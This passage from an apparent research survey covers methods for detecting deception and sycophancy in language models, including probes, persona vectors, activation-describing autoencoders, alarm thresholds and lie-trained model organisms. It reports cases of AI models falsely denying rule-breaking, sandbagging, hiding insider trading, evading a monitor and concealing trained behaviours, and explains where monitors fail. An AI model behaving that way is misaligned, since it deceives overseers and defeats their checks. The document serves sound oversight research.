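*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried another repair, which groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately to suppress the distraction. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and concluded that it did not change their overall picture. For each mathematics problem, they gave Llama 3.1 8B one right and one wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods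 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost far less from superficial changes to the text, with drops of less than five points from extra punctuation and less than two from a change of tense.

Rare failures cause a different problem. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, none of the methods trained on that set separated malicious from safe commands with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on Llama 70B, but only 0.67 on Llama 8B. Labels from an easy, unrelated task can evidently help more than unlabelled examples of the real one. Canavan and colleagues could detect these problems only because they had the right answers. On a question that nobody can answer, a probe that followed the user's opinion would go unnoticed.

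### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) replaced hand-labelled examples with a description of the trait, which for sycophancy is a sentence or two on what sycophantic behaviour is. A language model turns the description into prompts, some calling for the trait and some for its opposite. The model under study answers under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model discards answers that don't show what the prompt called for. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the remaining sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers.

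Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) report in *Playing Devil's Advocate* that steering with a vector found this way changes how sycophantic the model is. Human judgement affects the vector through the description and the judge model. If the description is mostly about flattery, the vector probably will be too. Judge models also disagree about hedged answers. The examples come from a model told to act sycophantically, so the vector has the same weakness as probes fitted on instructed lies.

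The procedure also requires the model to act out the trait when prompted. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction. Researchers could still take one from a related, fine-tuned version of the model, but that requires finding or making such a version.

Developers can also apply a persona vector while fine-tuning a model on data that might otherwise teach it the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audits this use on several open models. Fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Applying the vector during fine-tuning kept the models coherent but only partially suppressed the trait. Steering at run time looked stronger, with expression below 6%. But the audit tested it on the original models, which showed much less of the trait to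 begin with, so the two results can't be compared directly.

The vectors may also overlap with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. This improved safety in most of the audit's runs, but one exception was the sycophancy run on Llama. Each result comes from a single run, so the exception could be due to chance. A developer who uses a sycophancy vector in training would still be wise to check afterwards that the model refuses harmful requests.

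### Ready-made roles

Kelkar and colleagues asked whether steering a model away from sycophancy requires a description of sycophancy. They took vectors from a public library of roles. Each vector is the model's average activation while playing a role minus its average activation as an ordinary assistant. The library's builders had filtered the model's answers for how well it stayed in the role, not for sycophancy. Kelkar's team added the vectors for a Skeptic, a Devil's Advocate and a Judge to a middle layer of two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. For comparison, they built a targeted vector from about 2,000 questions with labelled sycophantic and honest answers.

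The test used 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states a view and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that view. The main measure is

log p(user's answer) − log p(other answer),

which falls as the model's preference for the user's side weakens. The table gives the change in this score, and the change in the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the user's answer. Before steering, that percentage was 59.7 for Gemma and 84 for Qwen.

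| Vector added | Gemma: score | Gemma: points | Qwen: score | Qwen: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The three role vectors averaged 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in the score on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Measured by how often the models chose the user's answer, the role vectors did slightly better than the targeted vector on Gemma but averaged only about 62% of its effect on Qwen, mainly because the Judge vector made Qwen less sure of the user's answer without often changing its choice. Random vectors also changed Qwen's score a good deal, and their effects varied widely, so part of the effect on Qwen may come from disturbing it in almost any direction.

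The team did use labels to choose the strength and direction of steering, which they tuned on separate sycophancy questions. A role's name didn't reliably predict which direction would work. Steering towards two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but steering away from them reduced it on Qwen. The tuning data didn't require examples of the model being caught in a failure, since the prompt determines which answer agrees with the user. But the philosophical questions have no agreed answers, so the drop in agreement with users can't show that the models' judgement improved.

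A model that had simply become contrary would also score well on this test. To check for this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. Qwen answered correctly on all 16 with no steering and with each of the Skeptic, Judge and targeted vectors. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it gave 13 clearly correct answers, seven of them on the true claims, and the grader couldn't settle the other three.

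This is weak evidence that steering leaves the model accurate when the user is right. Eight correct answers out of eight are compatible with a true error rate of around 30%. The claims were also easy (one was that 2 + 2 = 4), and steering is more likely to make the model disagree needlessly when it is unsure. The grader was an AI model that could see which vector had produced each answer, and most of the saved answers were cut off at 500 characters. Nobody ran the check on Gemma.

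### Describing activations in words

With the methods above, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method at Anthropic that doesn't require this. It uses two language models. The verbalizer receives a single activation, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to compute the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original h, and the researchers report success as

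1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model under study, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The method therefore starts from one model's guesses about the contents of another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

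The descriptions can contain things that the model's text leaves out. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, while the model's output contained no such reasoning. The descriptions can also mention deception when the model apparently did not plan to deceive. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, and they used a separate technique to confirm that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool.

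Since nobody can look up what an activation means, the team checked the descriptions indirectly:

- On five tasks where they knew what the activation ought to contain, the descriptions became more informative with training, though on one task accuracy rose only from 83 to 86%.
- Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, which counts against a hidden code between the two models.
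- Editing a description and steering with the resulting difference could change behaviour. Replacing a rabbit with a mouse in the description of a half-finished couplet changed the rhyme about half the time.
- Descriptions mentioned being tested more often when the model really was in a test, and tended to do so less when the researchers made the test more realistic.

The check closest to sycophancy used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor that could talk to this model and read descriptions of its activations identified the motive without seeing any training data, which auditors with earlier tools had not reliably done. However, descriptions from a later layer showed individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

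The descriptions also include invented details. One description of a passage about Korean history named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But the team could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, and they have no equivalent check for a claim that the model intends to mislead someone.

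Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective is at fault, because a description can identify the right activation and still be wrong about what it does. One of Anthropic's own results supports them. Deleting a false claim hurt reconstruction less than deleting a true one, but false claims related to the topic were more useful than unrelated ones. For example, naming the wrong king of the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise asks what a single reconstruction score can establish about the separate claims in a description.

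To reduce false claims in the descriptions, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of the original method's single best guess. On three families of open models, this slowed the growth of false claims and kept the descriptions as useful. The method also takes too much compute to run on every token while training a model, because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Developers could run a linear probe on every token.

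Training the verbalizer for longer is not a reliable solution either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests of whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model, or that the model made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but on some it later declined. The reconstruction score can't show when that happens, so deciding when to stop training requires cases in which researchers already know what the model did.

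## Fitting a probe and setting its alarm threshold

After labelling examples, researchers must choose which activations the probe uses, fit its weights and decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Much later work on lie detection follows the choices that Apollo Research made for Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025). The researchers fitted probes on two sets of examples. One paired simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

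The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers nevertheless called this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold differently from the published description. Correcting the discrepancy lowered the catch rate on the role-playing test set from 96% to 73.2%.

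### Choosing the layer

Probes tend to work best near the middle of a model. Researchers often choose a layer by cross-validation. They divide the training examples into five parts, fit a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Llama-3.3-70B for a probe that detects conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined.

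If all the examples are of one kind, cross-validation can favour a layer where the probe picks up some peculiarity of that kind. Ying and colleagues reduced this risk by ranking layers by how well a probe fitted to one type of true and false statement worked on the other types. They chose layer 33, whereas Apollo had used layer 22 of the same model.

The exact layer seems to have little effect on AUROC; in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments on this model, it explained 5.8% of the variance in performance. But Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo's own team noted that a small change, such as a different layer, could greatly alter the catch rate at a fixed threshold. So it makes sense to compare layers by their catch rate at the intended false positive rate as well as by AUROC. *Telling FIBS* avoids choosing a single layer by combining the probes from its six layers.

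### Choosing the tokens and pooling their scores

A probe can score every token, but an alarm needs one number for the model's whole answer. Apollo's probe averages its scores across the answer's tokens.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining, or pooling, the scores. The table shows the results of five of them on invented answers in which one or two tokens score 6 and the rest, always including the last, score 0.

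| Pooling rule | Two adjacent high tokens among 8 | Two adjacent high tokens among 800 | One high token among 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Softmax (each score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/5)) | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Highest average over two neighbouring tokens | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Averaging a probe's token scores works on short answers but dilutes a brief signal in long ones. Taking the maximum score preserves the signal, but one stray high score can set off the alarm. A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average.

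The sixth rule, attention pooling, learns which tokens should count. It uses two lists of weights, q and v, and gives the answer the score

Σ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ).

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j, v measures the property of interest, and q determines how much the token contributes. Attention, softmax and the mean did best in this comparison, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole text. Using only the last token did consistently badly. Attention pooling still made crude mistakes. For example, the probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message with the word "emergency" removed.

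The probe should also score the kind of tokens it was fitted on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token to every token and kept the highest score. In all six comparisons, this gave a lower AUROC than scoring only the last token, by up to 0.10.

A follow-up question can also produce a more informative token for the probe to read. Cooney and colleagues asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and fitted a probe to the activation at its "yes" or "no". The probe doesn't have to rely on the model's answer, since the training examples include lies that the model went on to deny. Across about 30 open models, this probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on prompted lies, compared with 0.84 for their version of Apollo's probe.

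### Long and multi-turn text

Pooling matters most when the text is much longer than the training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. These probes detect requests for cyberattack help in the user's input, not deception in the model's answer. But a lie in a long report poses the same pooling problem as a malicious request in a long prompt.

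The researchers fitted the probes without any long prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. In the long attacks, the malicious request came before, after or in the middle of the code. The multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several messages. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
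|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Maximum of a running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention over the whole text | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention within short windows, then the maximum | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |

With the mean, the probe missed almost every long attack. With the maximum of a running average, it caught nearly all of them but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Attention handled multi-turn text better than the mean did, but it also diluted the signal over a whole long prompt, because its weights must add up to 1. If the decisive token has 148 times the weight of every other token, it receives 60% of the total weight among 100 tokens and 0.15% among 100,000.

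The method in the last row solves most of this problem by computing the attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeping the highest result, so the decisive token is averaged with only nine others, however long the text is. Including long prompts in the training data also worked. The resulting probe missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training it was 22 times as expensive.

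The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two rows, which use linear probes. The attention probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, and the researchers had tuned the training set-up for probes of that size. On other data, their linear probe did clearly worse than an ordinary logistic regression. But this disadvantage can't explain why the same linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

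### Fitting the weights and holding out data

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that make the following quantity as small as possible:

average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + λ‖w‖².

Here s = w·h + b is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, and y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A deceptive example that scores 3 adds 0.05 to the sum before averaging, while one that scores −3 adds 3.05, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

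Without a penalty, a probe can memorise its examples. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, and a probe with that many weights can almost always reproduce the labels of a few hundred examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Ying and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in their data lay in fewer than 100 dimensions, which leaves thousands in which a probe can mistake small chance patterns for a signal. They tried six penalty strengths between 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 and chose 10⁻⁴. Natarajan and colleagues first rescaled every entry of the activations to the same variance, and found that a strength of 1 worked best. The right value depends on the scale of the activations and the exact formula, so it doesn't carry over from one project to another.

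The builder needs two sets of examples that were not used to fit the probe. The first, a validation set, is for choosing the layer, the pooling rule and λ. The builder leaves the second, a test set, alone until the end and reports the result on it, since the best of many attempts on the validation set will look better than it is. Related examples belong in the same set, because if the honest version of a statement is in the training data and the deceptive version is in the test data, the test is partly of familiar material. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes this rule a condition of any valid claim about a monitor.

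A probe that does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones probably has too weak a penalty. If it does well on held-out examples from the same source and badly on a new source, a stronger penalty may not be enough, because the training examples may be too narrow. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe fitted on synthetic conversations by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting. GPT-4o could supply those labels because the stakes of a conversation are usually visible in its text. For deception, labelled examples from real use would have to come from cases where someone had already caught the model deceiving.

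### Setting the threshold

Apollo's method for setting the threshold requires no examples of deception. The builder runs the probe on ordinary chat answers and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. If nearly all of these answers are honest, the false positive rate on such chat is about 1%.

This reasoning doesn't work for sycophancy, which is common in ordinary chat. If 10% of the answers are sycophantic, a threshold that flags 1% of all answers can catch at most a tenth of the sycophantic ones. A sycophancy probe therefore needs a set of answers that somebody has either checked are free of sycophancy or constructed that way.

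The discrepancy that Cooney and colleagues found is in this step. Apollo's paper describes averaging the token scores within each answer and setting a threshold that 1% of answers exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and used the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. The two thresholds can differ a lot when answers vary in length. Suppose 97 ordinary answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 0.2, and three have five tokens each, all scoring 0.8. The high-scoring tokens are 15 out of 9,715, so the top 1% of tokens begins below 0.2. A threshold there flags at least the three short answers, which are 3% of all answers. To flag no more than 1%, the threshold has to rise to 0.8, and the probe then misses every lie that scores between the two thresholds.

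The number of ordinary answers matters too. If a threshold's true false positive rate is above α, the chance that m independent honest answers all score below it is less than (1 − α)^m. A builder who places the threshold at the highest of the m scores can therefore be confident that the rate is at most α, with a risk δ of being wrong, if

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Gao calculates that setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, with a 5% risk of error, requires a sample of at least 59 answers. The same formula gives at least 299 for a 1% rate. Neither sample size guarantees the intended rate if the answers in use differ from those in the sample. When Gao monitored an agent for signs that it was about to obey malicious instructions planted in its data, thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7 to 20.0% on new cases.

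One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases. This is possible because AUROC averages over all pairs of good and bad answers, while a strict threshold depends on the few good answers with the highest scores. If 10% of honest answers score above every deceptive one, and the deceptive ones score above all the rest, the AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that flags 5% of honest answers catches no deception. The gap was smaller for the probes of McKenzie and colleagues, which had a mean AUROC above 0.91. At a 1% false positive rate, the best one caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

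A builder with labelled failures can also set the threshold according to how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of error rates that gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The first weight is so high because attacks are very rare.

### How many alarms are right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe catches 95 of the deceptive answers but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. About 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

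In general, if π is the share of answers that are deceptive,

share of alarms that are right = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The next table moves the threshold of an imaginary probe while the number of deceptive answers stays at 100 in 100,000.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Deceptive answers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
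|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Starting point | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Lower | 99% | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold catches four more deceptive answers but also adds 3,996 false alarms. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the work grows from about 91 hours to about 425. Raising the threshold saves most of that work but leaves 30 deceptive answers undetected.

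The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common deception is, which no developer knows for ordinary use. If 1,000 of the 100,000 answers were deceptive, 49% of the alarms from the probe at the starting point would be correct. If only ten were deceptive, about 1% would be. The probe's AUROC would be the same in both cases. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured this effect with a detector of economic announcements in stock-market data. None of the detections were false when every candidate date had an announcement, but 82% were false when only about a tenth of the dates did. For the same reason, a test set with as many lies as honest answers does not show what share of alarms will be correct in use.

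Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each honest answer independently has a 1% chance of triggering one, a conversation with 20 honest answers has an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Gao therefore argues for setting the threshold on the unit a reviewer handles, such as a whole task. For a chatbot, that would mean calibrating on the highest score in each ordinary conversation rather than on single answers.

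Developers can also make alarms more useful by monitoring fewer answers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against impersonation, suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks may be more common and a false alarm is easier to justify. The acceptable false positive rate also depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues consider their probes too weak to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but they think a rate of 20 to 40% could be acceptable when the probes are a first filter before a closer check.

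## Testing whether a probe detects deception or something that accompanies it

A probe's error rates hold only for answers like the ones in its test set, and in most test sets something else accompanies the deception. The model may lie because it was told to or because it is playing a dishonest character, or it may lie only on one format of question. A probe that detects the instruction, the character or the format will then score as well as one that detects deception, and adding more examples from the same source won't reveal the difference. A useful test includes deceptive answers in which the instruction, character or format is changed or absent.

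| What the test changes | What the probe may have been detecting |
|---|---|
| The kind of lie | The scenario or the format of the answers |
| The writing style or the length of the conversation | Tone, or the position of the lie |
| The origin of the lie, from a prompt to training | The instruction to lie |
| The truth of the statement, which misleads without being false | Falsehood |

### New kinds of lie

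Apollo's probes seemed to detect new kinds of lie on Llama-3.3-70B, including concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). A 2026 experiment on five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, had much worse results. It used Apollo's released responses for role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging, and fitted a separate probe on each set for each model. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out responses from the same set, but across 30 tests on the other sets it was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

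The probes fitted on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses backwards in all five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Reversing their scores would raise the AUROCs to about 0.73 to 0.84, but a builder would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the scores needed reversing.

The difference in format is a likely cause, since the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging set, even the probe on the smallest model scored at least 0.99, which suggests that the set contains an easy cue. The experiment may also have put the probes at a disadvantage, because the 70B model wrote all the responses. The small models were processing another model's lies and may not have represented them as lies. Researchers call such text *off-policy*, and text that the model under study wrote itself *on-policy*.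 The result therefore doesn't refute Apollo's findings on the larger model, but it does show that a good score within one set can be weak evidence that a probe detects deception.

If a tester refits the probe on each dataset, success shows that the activations somehow distinguish the answers in that dataset. Testing whether what the probe learned carries over to other datasets requires keeping it fixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting both results.

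Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built the benchmark *Liars' Bench* (2025) for this kind of test. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, and detectors that work on one type often fail on another, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo's probe was near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. The fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues also failed on new types of lies.

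Some of these failures may be due to the benchmark's labels. In one setting, the model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is asked in a harmless way. Cooney and colleagues checked the answer key using a model without the usual safety restrictions. Its answers differed from the key for 34% of the Llama 3.3 70B responses that the benchmark had labelled as lies. If all of those responses were honest, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies. The checking model also makes mistakes, so the true share is uncertain.

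A probe can have a high overall catch rate even if it misses most lies of one kind. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a probe on deceptive responses, most of which followed an instruction to deceive. The probe separated these instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly. It flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from an 8B model and 2% of those from a 70B model. Uninstructed lies made up 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses and 122 of the larger model's 2,928. If the probe had caught every instructed lie, its overall catch rates would therefore have been 92% and 96%.

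*Scaling Trends* does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. But a monitor is most useful for lies that are hard to notice. Other tests of uninstructed deception may be easier. Luikham counts Apollo's insider-trading scenario as spontaneous deception, but that scenario gives the model a trade to hide, which may produce more blatant lies than it would tell without that pressure. Because "uninstructed" can cover cases of very different difficulty, researchers should report results for them separately.

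### New styles and longer conversations

A probe can fail when the style changes, even if the kind of lie stays the same. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean examples but fell sharply under eight changes of style. Adding examples in several styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from that data.

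Suppose the first number in an activation tracks deception and the second tracks how formal the wording is. In the training set, honest answers are casual and average (0, 0), while lies are formal and average (1, 3). A probe that adds the two numbers separates them perfectly. In use, however, a formal honest answer at (0, 3) scores 3, while a casual lie at (1, 0) scores 1. If the training set includes honest and deceptive answers in both styles, formality no longer predicts the label, and the probe has to rely on the first number.

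This repair deals with style, but the same study found that transfer between kinds of deception failed for a different reason. The directions for the different kinds did not line up, and the choice of layer did not explain the failure. A single direction gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, whereas probes using five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

The study also tested whether the probes were detecting uncertainty rather than deception. Lying might make a model less certain about its next word, in which case a probe for uncertainty would appear to detect lies. Removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes were not detecting uncertainty.

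Probes can also fail on longer conversations. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on the last-token activations of two 8-billion-parameter models for true and false statements. The probes did well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but very poorly when unrelated talk followed it. Accuracy improved greatly when a fixed closing phrase asked the model to assess the conversation for truth and lies. A phrase asking it to count letters helped too, but less, so part of the gain came from ending every conversation the same way.

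The researchers first subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which a monitor couldn't do for a single new conversation. They also took the falsehoods from existing data sets and placed them in prepared conversations, so the experiment shows only that a model's representation of a false statement it didn't produce fades from the last token. Averaging the scores over the whole answer partly avoids this problem but dilutes a brief signal.

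### Restricting a probe to directions that transfer

If a probe fails because it relies on features of its training set, limiting which directions it can use may help. Researchers usually choose among *principal components*, the directions along which a collection of activations varies most. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (ICML 2026) reports that when probes on Llama-3.1-8B were restricted to a small subset of these components, those fitted on one setting did nearly as well on three others as probes fitted directly on those settings.

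That result shows that a good subset of components exists, but a builder still has to find it. The method has a language model compare the training examples with the highest and lowest readings for each component and judge whether the contrast looks like deception in general or a peculiarity of the source. Keeping the best-scoring components closed 78% of the performance gap between an ordinary probe and one fitted on the target setting when the target was insider trading, but only 25% when it was sandbagging. The method could also discard a component for a kind of deception that the judge fails to identify in the examples.

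*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* derived its probe directions from role-play. A small Llama model answered questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The researchers averaged the activations for each character, took the three leading components of these averages, and fitted probes using only these components. The probes transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of five sets of deceptive answers, three of them from Liars' Bench. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had done worst, but accuracy sometimes fell on new examples from the same source as the training set.

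The same work has one of the few transfer tests for sycophancy. Its five sycophancy sets fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. A probe fitted on one form of sycophancy may therefore not catch another. Restricting the directions improved transfer between the clusters. However, the sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each, so a difference of 0.1 in AUROC for any one pair could easily be chance. Both models were also small.

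More varied training data does not reliably fix a probe either. Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on the more varied instructions written by Natarajan and colleagues, then tested it on 31 models prompted to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, but results differed between models. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on its predecessor, Qwen 3.5 27B. A builder therefore has to test a fix on each model, which requires labelled examples.

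### Reflexes and strategies

Labelling is hardest for *strategic* deception, the kind that worries safety researchers most, in which a model says something because of the false belief it will create in someone else. Smith and colleagues, who want to detect this kind, distinguish it from simpler behaviour with examples from animals and people. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets it let out. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a view of what an opponent will think. To tell a habit from a strategy, a researcher can change what the audience believes. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit.

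Language models present the same ambiguity. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications and earned rewards for decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get round the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely. If a probe for strategic deception gives these summaries a low score, that could mean either that the probe missed the deception or that there was no plan to detect.

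An early version of Liars' Bench had a similar problem. In the prompt, the user says that a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A deceiver doesn't usually explain the deception to the victim, so the model was probably trying to refuse while obeying the demand for a letter. A later version of the benchmark uses a less heavy-handed prompt, and other models may react differently.

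Models may also recognise the tests as artificial. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to misstate facts, and asked whether they would expect to see them in real use. The larger and newer models generally rated most of the MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Asking about a prompt encourages doubt about it, so these answers don't prove that the model doubts the scenario while responding to it.

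The distinction between a habit and a strategy matters less for some purposes. A company whose software agent claims to have run tests it never ran will want to catch the false claim whether it comes from habit or strategy. But a developer who relies on a probe to rule out scheming needs evidence that the probe detects scheming, and success at detecting habitual false claims provides little.

### Lies that a model was trained to tell

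Researchers can train a model to lie without being prompted to. A model deliberately trained to behave badly is called a *model organism*. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have come to believe the new claim, or it may produce the sentence reflexively. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly concealing. The builders of several families had checked only that the models behaved as intended.

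Many of these organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, which answers questions about itself unreliably. Before any such training, it falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective. An organism built on it may deny an objective that it can't detect, which wouldn't be a lie.

The researchers therefore built 13 organisms of their own from two related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before answering. The organisms have seven hidden behaviours between them. One organism treats the user as female in its answers but denies knowing the user's gender. Another makes deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English and denies doing so. Others invent citations on AI safety or subtly promote themselves over rival systems.

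To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and generated about 2,000 questions. They collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt and had GPT-5.5 make small edits for consistency. They kept only the responses whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief, then fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt.

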